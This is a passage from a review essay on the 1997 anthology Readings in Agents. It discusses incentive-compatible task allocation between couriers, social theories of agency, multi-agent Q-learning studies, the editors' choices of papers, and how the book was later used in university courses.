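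If A hides the parcel for the 1 km mark, it appears to have only 6 km of driving, since the 5 km mark is 3 km away in the other direction. A can then reasonably refuse an 8 km lap. The only efficient deal left is for B to deliver all the declared parcels, and B drives no farther than it would alone. A secretly delivers the hidden parcel, driving 2 km instead of the expected 4 km had it told the truth.

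Rosenschein and Zlotkin's remedy is to put all the declared parcels in one pile and toss a weighted coin for the whole pile. The rule sets the odds so that the product of the two couriers' expected savings is as large as possible. Let $c_A$ and $c_B$ be the declared costs of working alone, $C$ the cost of delivering the pile, and $p$ the chance that A has to do it. The savings are $c_A-pC$ and $c_B-(1-p)C$. Their sum doesn't depend on $p$, so the product is largest when the two are equal:

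$$p=\frac12+\frac{c_A-c_B}{2C}$$

If both are honest, $p$ is one half. If A hides the parcel, $p$ falls to 3/8, but A still has to deliver the hidden parcel. With probability 3/8, A drives the full lap and drops the parcel off on the way. Otherwise, A makes a separate trip of 2 km. The expected distance is 3/8 × 8 + 5/8 × 2 = 4.25 km, slightly more than an honest courier drives.

Inventing a parcel tends to backfire too, because it increases the work A declares and so the chance that A has to deliver the pile. Where A would still gain from the lie, it may have to hand over a parcel that doesn't exist, and a large enough fine removes the incentive. But a courier who can produce a real parcel on the spot can still gain in some road networks. Honesty is always the best strategy under this rule only if extra tasks never add more work to a large load than to a smaller load contained in it. Sending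 faxes meets this condition if agents pay only for each connection, but delivering parcels over an arbitrary road network does not.

The result also depends on both agents knowing the costs of every route and keeping to the deal. Rosenschein and Zlotkin found lying harder to prevent when one agent's actions can help or hinder another's. Still, they showed that a system's designers can sometimes remove the motive for lying without inspecting anyone's code, which matters in the open networks the editors had in mind. A later paper in the chapter, by Maier Fenster, Sarit Kraus and Rosenschein, is about agents that can't communicate. They coordinate by choosing whichever option stands out, as two people who lose each other in a strange town might both head for the main station.

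### Knowledge and action in groups

Both approaches start from individuals who have their own goals before they meet anyone, whereas Les Gasser's 1991 paper on social conceptions of knowledge and action starts from the group. In Rao and Georgeff's logic, Ana's commitment to see the dentist is a fact about her own intentions. On Gasser's view, much of what keeps the appointment in place lies outside her, in the receptionist's diary, the dentist's working hours, and the morning off her employer has given her. If Ana privately changes her mind, the appointment still stands and she may have to pay for missing it. Knowledge is also social on this view. It is a fact that Ana "needs" a filling partly because dentists agree on how to read an X-ray.

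Carl Hewitt and Jeff Inman, also writing in 1991, wanted distributed AI to move from the study of intelligent agents to a science of open systems. Participants in a large open system hold conflicting information, and none of them has the authority or the complete facts to settle every dispute by deduction. The system's behavior therefore depends on how they negotiate, and it cannot be predicted from their individual beliefs alone.

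Jaime Sichman and colleagues took a more moderate position, which is easier to program. Each of their agents keeps a record of the others' goals, abilities, resources and plans, and uses it to work out who depends on whom. The knowledge is still inside individual agents, but it is mostly about their relations with others. Ana depends on the dentist for a filling, and the dentist depends on patients like Ana for an income. Because they need each other for different goals, they have reason to make an exchange, whereas two people who need each other to carry the same sofa have reason to cooperate.

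Gasser, like Hewitt and Inman, identified a gap in the logics of single agents but gave programmers less to build with than those logics did. Rao and Georgeff partly conceded the point in *BDI Agents*, where they argue that beliefs, desires and intentions are necessary in domains like air traffic control but don't argue that they are sufficient. The editors seem to have favored the social side. Their test for agenthood made sociability the mark of an agent, and Huhns and Stephens later recommended viewing systems of intelligent agents "in societal terms".

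The papers on cooperation are more practical. Keith Decker and Victor Lesser, for example, describe a family of coordination methods in which agents exchange parts of their plans. If one agent's task must finish before another's can start, the first agent can commit to a deadline.

### Learning with and without sharing

An agent can also learn to work with others by trial and error. Tan (1993), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared learners that cooperate with learners that don't. Hunters chase randomly moving prey on a 10-by-10 grid. A hunter sees only the squares near it, gains a reward for a capture and pays a small penalty for every other move. Each hunter uses Q-learning, which keeps an estimate $Q(x,a)$ of the long-term value of taking action $a$ in situation $x$. After a move that brings reward $r$ and leads to situation $y$, the hunter updates the estimate:

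$$Q(x,a)\leftarrow Q(x,a)+\beta\,[\,r+\gamma \max_b Q(y,b)-Q(x,a)\,]$$

Here $\beta$ sets how fast the hunter learns and $\gamma$ how much it values later rewards.

Tan tried three kinds of cooperation. In the first, two hunters told each other what they saw. With the longest of three ranges of vision, this helped during training and afterwards. With the shortest range, it slowed training because a short-sighted partner couldn't keep the prey in view long enough to be useful.

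In the second, either of two hunters could catch the prey alone, and they shared what they had learned. Some pairs used a common policy, others averaged their policies every 10, 50 or 200 steps, and others replayed each other's successful hunts. All the pairs learned faster than independent hunters over the first few hundred trials, but in the end they performed no better. Part of the early advantage came from extra practice, since a common policy receives both hunters' experience at every step. Learning from an expert's hunts gave the largest improvement.

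The third kind of task required both hunters to reach the prey together. Hunters that could sense their partners, or that told each other what they saw, learned slowly at first but eventually performed better than independent hunters ever did. The slow start makes sense because tracking a partner multiplies the situations a hunter has to learn about. A hunter that sees two squares in every direction distinguishes 26 situations, one for each of the prey's 25 possible positions and one for no prey in sight. If it also tracks a partner over the same area, it has 26 × 26 = 676 situations to learn about. Tan warned that the number of situations can grow exponentially with the number of agents.

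Sandip Sen, Mahendra Sekaran and John Hale showed in 1994 that agents can sometimes coordinate without sharing information. In their study, two agents push the same block and have to keep it on a desired path. Neither knows anything about the other, and each learns only from how closely the block follows the path. If the block needs a total push of 10 units and one agent has settled on 6, the other gets its best results by pushing with 4, and it learns to do so without knowing it has a partner. Sen and colleagues found that the agents learned complementary policies of this kind, and they studied how the learning rate affects whether and how fast the two agents settle on stable policies.

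The two studies are compatible. The block's movement constantly shows both agents how well they are doing together, so they have less need to communicate. Tan's hunters get a reward only when they catch something, and on the joint task they need to know where their partner is.

Researchers still haven't settled when independent learning is good enough. Lee, Ganapathi Subramanian and Crowley (2021), in *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments*, note that independent learners have no theoretical guarantee of finding the best policy, and that earlier studies had reported good results in some domains and bad ones in others. Pushing boxes is still a test problem. In *Efficient Training in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), agents that push from opposite sides cancel each other out while exploring, and the proposed solution is a shared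 pool of information. Atif, Haji and colleagues (2026), in *Embodiment-Induced Coordination Regimes in Tabular Multi-Agent Q-Learning*, returned to a grid much like Tan's, with limits on the agents' speed and stamina. They found that learning values centrally gave no consistent advantage and often did worse than fully independent learning, even when the agents could see everything. Central learning differs from Tan's exchange of sightings, so this doesn't overturn the 1993 result, but it does suggest that adding coordination to the learning process can do more harm than good.

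### What the editors included and left out

The editors included their own work, such as Singh's paper on speech acts, and several papers by people they knew well. Huhns (2025), in *All Publications and Presentations*, lists a 1997 paper on databases that he and Singh wrote with Ksiezyk and Woelk, and his work from the 1980s with Stephens and Bonnell. All four of these colleagues have papers in the anthology. So do Gasser, who had edited a book with Huhns, and Gerhard Weiss, who edited a journal issue on multiagent learning with him in 1998. Some of this was unavoidable in such a small field, and any survey of distributed AI would have had to consider Gasser. But what the editors had seen built at MCC and in South Carolina probably influenced their choice of applications.

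The book does not include Reid Smith's original paper on the contract net, although it has Sandholm and Lesser's extension of it. Bond and Gasser had already reprinted Smith's paper in their 1988 anthology, along with Rosenschein's first paper on deals between rational agents. Huhns and Singh chose later work on both topics. This made sense for readers who owned both books, but a student with only the newer one would read about bundled contracts and penalties for withdrawal without having seen the simple protocol they modify.

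The lack of any paper by Rodney Brooks is harder to justify. Brooks built robots at MIT from layers of simple behaviours that connected sensors to motors, with no central model of the world and no explicit plans. His work was the best-known challenge to the idea that an agent needs beliefs and intentions, and it would have made a good counterweight to Rao and Georgeff. Decker, one of the chapter's authors, assigned Brooks a week after Shoham in a 2006 course, *Multi-Agent Systems*. The argument about planning and reaction applies to software, the anthology's subject, as well as to robots. The publisher advertised the book as "the most comprehensive overview of the agent world available", but it fell short on this question.

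## Use in teaching and research since 1998

Müller (1998), in the survey *Architectures and applications of intelligent agents*, named *Readings in Agents* as one of six general introductions to the area. Readers who missed Brooks's robots in the anthology could find them in this survey. It began with reactive agents like Brooks's, which respond directly to what they sense, and then covered agents that plan and agents that negotiate. Jeff White reviewed the anthology the same year for the *Journal of the American Society for Information Science*, so it was also known outside AI.

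In *A Perspective on Software Agents Research* (1999), Nwana and Ndumu, who worked at British Telecommunications, listed the anthology among the signs of "a quickly maturing area", along with three new conference series, a journal and the standards work of FIPA. But they asked how much progress researchers had really made since 1994, and thought it debatable whether there had been much in multiagent systems beyond the consolidation of older work.

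Nwana and Ndumu's test case is a traveller going from a town outside London to a city on the American East Coast. A software travel agent is supposed to find the airlines, railways and hotels and negotiate with their programs, so it needs information about which services exist. Agent systems used directories for this, much like Lockheed's matchmaker, but people had to maintain them by hand. Nwana and Ndumu had seen very little work on how an agent in a truly open network could find new sources itself or detect that an old one was out of date.

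The travel agent must also send requests that the airline's system understands. Nwana and Ndumu took part in FIPA's work, yet they expected its language to have the same problems as KQML. Nobody really knew when to use most of the message types, and their own demonstrations needed only a few. They doubted that more formal definitions would help, because the average programmer is not an expert in modal logic.

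Nwana and Ndumu were most worried about vocabulary. "First leg" has a clear meaning in a travel itinerary but may mean something else in another context, so an agent has to know what the sender is trying to do before it can interpret the message. KQML and FIPA's language separated the message type, the task and the subject matter into layers, which Nwana and Ndumu thought unrealistic. They found few papers on the problem. They thought planning and coordination were in better shape, partly because researchers could borrow from established AI.

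This criticism only partly applies to the anthology, since Wiederhold's mediators and SIMS both deal with mismatched vocabularies. But SIMS needed a person to describe each source, and Nwana and Ndumu thought such manual work would keep agent systems closed. Language models have since reduced the vocabulary problem but have helped less with discovery. An agent can now read any airline's website, but it still needs a way to tell a reliable seller from a fraudulent one.

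### In the classroom

A graduate course on Web agents and mobile computing at the University of Western Ontario used the book. Ghenniwa (2003), in *ES595a Course Outlines & Schedule*, assigned the editors' opening survey in the first week and the chapter on applications in the eleventh. Most of the reading came from two textbooks, Michael Wooldridge's *An Introduction to MultiAgent Systems* (2001), used in six of the 14 weeks, and *Multiagent Systems* (1999), edited by Gerhard Weiss, used in five.

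A longer list for the same course, *Readings*, includes more of the anthology: sections 3.1, 4.3 and 4.4 for communication, 4.3 for coordination, and 4.3 and 4.4 for cooperation, each time alongside chapters from Weiss. These are probably among the "supplementary readings" in Ghenniwa's weekly outline. The list also cites Rao and Georgeff's 1991 paper under agent architecture, but from the original conference proceedings, although the anthology reprints it. Ghenniwa seems to have treated the anthology as one source of papers among several.

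Singh recommended the book but did not require it for CSC 791f, his course on advanced electronic commerce at North Carolina State in about 2000. It was his second recommendation, after Weiss's textbook. He asked students to talk to him before buying any of the recommended books, and promised to give the department his royalties from their copies. A book of research papers suited the course because students had to present technical papers. The presentation counted for 30 per cent of the marks and a project for half.

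Singh's course had moved some way from the anthology's topics. The anthology's chapter on models of agency begins with beliefs and intentions, and none of its five groups of papers is about law. The course covered "psychological abstractions, briefly" and gave much more attention to social, ethical and legal ones. Students learned about commitments, organisations, obligations and contracts, and about the jurist Wesley Hohfeld's distinctions between rights, duties, powers and immunities. This emphasis fits Singh's 1998 argument for social commitments.

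At South Carolina, Huhns's university, José Vidal taught the graduate course on multiagent systems without the anthology. The University of South Carolina's *782 Calendar* (2001) lists readings from Weiss for 11 of the 22 class meetings, including the chapter by Huhns and Larry Stephens. Much of the other reading was too recent for a 1997 book, including FIPA specifications from 2001, articles on the Semantic Web (a plan to make the meaning of Web pages readable by machines), and manuals for JADE and FIPA-OS, two software kits for building agents.

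*Teaching Multiagent Systems* (Vidal, Buhler and Goradia, 2004) reports that the course ran six times between 1999 and 2003, with 10 to 20 students each time. So 60 to 120 students at Huhns's university learned the subject from Weiss's and Wooldridge's books. By autumn 2005, Wooldridge's book was the course textbook (Vidal, *CSCE 782*).

### What the textbooks offered

Wooldridge's publisher advertised *An Introduction to Multi-agent Systems* as the first textbook explicitly designed for a course on the subject, according to the description on World of Books. Weiss's publisher had made a similar claim two years earlier. Weiss's book has exercises and a twenty-page glossary, and Wooldridge's came with a website of sample exercises and lecture slides. Teachers needed this kind of material, which research papers don't include. NC State University's *Schedule for CSC 791c*, for a course on agents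 that probably ran in autumn 1999, fits seven homework assignments, three quizzes and three exercise sessions into 30 lectures.

Textbooks also begin with more basic material than the anthology. Huhns and Stephens, for example, introduce speech acts with John asking Mary to close the window, whereas the anthology covers them in papers like Singh's, which formally defines when they succeed. John's words are the *locution*, his meaning them as a request is the *illocution*, and Mary's closing the window, if she does it, is the *perlocution*. "I am cold" could be a statement, a request for a sweater or a demand for more heating, and a language for agents has to remove this ambiguity by labelling each message with its type.

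Huhns and Stephens also sort agents by the messages they can handle:

| Kind of agent | Receives statements | Answers questions | Makes statements | Asks questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Yes | No | No | No |
| Passive | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Active | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Peer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The chapter sets out the parts of a KQML message only after this. A student who has read these pages is much better prepared for Labrou and Finin's conditions on what an agent must believe before it sends a *tell*. The chapter was still in use in 2005, when UT Austin's *CS378* offered its first 19 pages as an alternative to the textbook chapter on communication.

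A survey or textbook can also follow an idea through several papers. Müller, for example, reports that Rao and Georgeff's 1991 logic met with criticism, because such logics had no complete set of axioms and no efficient implementation, and so had little influence on the systems people built. Rao and Georgeff replied in 1992 with an interpreter, a loop that a programmer could actually write. On each pass, the program does the following:

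1. It lists the options that recent events have opened up.
2. It chooses among them and adds its choices to its intentions.
3. It acts, and takes in any new events.
4. It drops whatever it has achieved or can no longer achieve.

The last step would make a program for Ana close to single-minded in its commitment to a filling. Müller also warns that Rao and Georgeff used "goal" and "desire" inconsistently over the years. A student can't learn any of this from the 1991 paper.

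Textbooks don't always do better on consistency, though. Vidal and colleagues complain that neither Weiss nor Wooldridge uses one notation for all aspects of multiagent system design, although they grant that this isn't easy. Vidal's group relied heavily on programming exercises instead. Students built teams for a simulated football tournament, which motivated them but involved no selfish agents and little need for the standard algorithms. Other assignments were small simulations, including one of a "mailmen problem", probably a version of the delivery problem that Rosenschein and Zlotkin had studied. A third kind of assignment, such as building a distributed meeting scheduler with FIPA software, worked badly, and Vidal dropped it. Students had to design their own communication protocols, but they spent most or all of their time writing and debugging code.

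Research papers often report what the researchers failed to prove or what may go wrong. Reprints keep these caveats, which anyone planning to extend the work needs to know, while textbook summaries tend to lose them. Examples include Rao and Georgeff's admission about their theorem on blind commitment and Tan's warning about adding more agents.

That may be why the anthology lasted longest in training for research. Royal Holloway's *Intelligent Agents and Multi-agent Systems Strand*, part of a master's degree by research, still listed it first among four main books in April 2012, ahead of the second edition of Wooldridge (2009). The order may not be significant, but the other three books had all appeared within about the previous four years. In the University of Oxford's *Multiagent Systems*, a course with a written exam, the same edition of Wooldridge is the set text and the anthology comes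 last under "other reading".

### Influence on what people studied

Dalhousie University's *Agent-Based Computing* course lists the anthology under advanced reference readings and begins with a definition of agents from Huhns and Singh (1998), which is very close to the one in their January 1997 column. These references do not show that the book changed what was taught. The course covered Java programming, neural networks, genetic algorithms, reinforcement learning and rule-based systems. Its outline includes the network programming that connects agents, but no topic on how they negotiate or understand each other. By the autumn of 1997, the editors had also set aside the definition used in the course in favour of the agenthood test, which would have been much harder to reconcile with a course on building single agents.

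Oxford's course has more in common with the anthology. It covers speech acts, KQML, bargaining over tasks and Agent0, the programming language that Shoham designed to demonstrate agent-oriented programming. But researchers already knew this work before the anthology reprinted papers on it, so Wooldridge would presumably have taught it anyway. The longest part of the syllabus is on decision-making among several agents, including voting, coalition formation and auctions for bundles of goods. Vidal and colleagues turned to the same subject in 2004, when they suggested *mechanism design*, the theory of how to write rules for self-interested participants, as a first step towards a common notation for the field.

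The anthology did include work on mechanism design, such as Rosenschein and Zlotkin's rule for couriers. But this was only one of five groups in the theory chapter, and the editors leaned towards societies and commitments. In these two courses, at least, the economic approach grew more than the one the editors favoured.

Royal Holloway may be an exception, because the anthology seems to have helped shape its course. The book is first on the course's book list. According to its description, the course introduces research areas that describe "models of agency", which is also the title of the anthology's theory chapter. One of the course's five parts, "Social Agency", covers speech acts, ontologies, coordination and systems in which agents follow norms. The lecturer, Kostas Stathis, could also have arrived at the same outline from his own research.

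The book's influence on research is even harder to find. When recent proposals for connecting language-model agents refer to earlier work, they mention KQML, FIPA's language and the contract net. That work is relevant because the proposals' designers face several of the problems that Nwana and Ndumu listed in 1999. But the anthology wasn't necessary to make these ideas known. Smith's contract net paper was already in Bond and Gasser's collection, and KQML's designers had presented their language at a conference in 1994.
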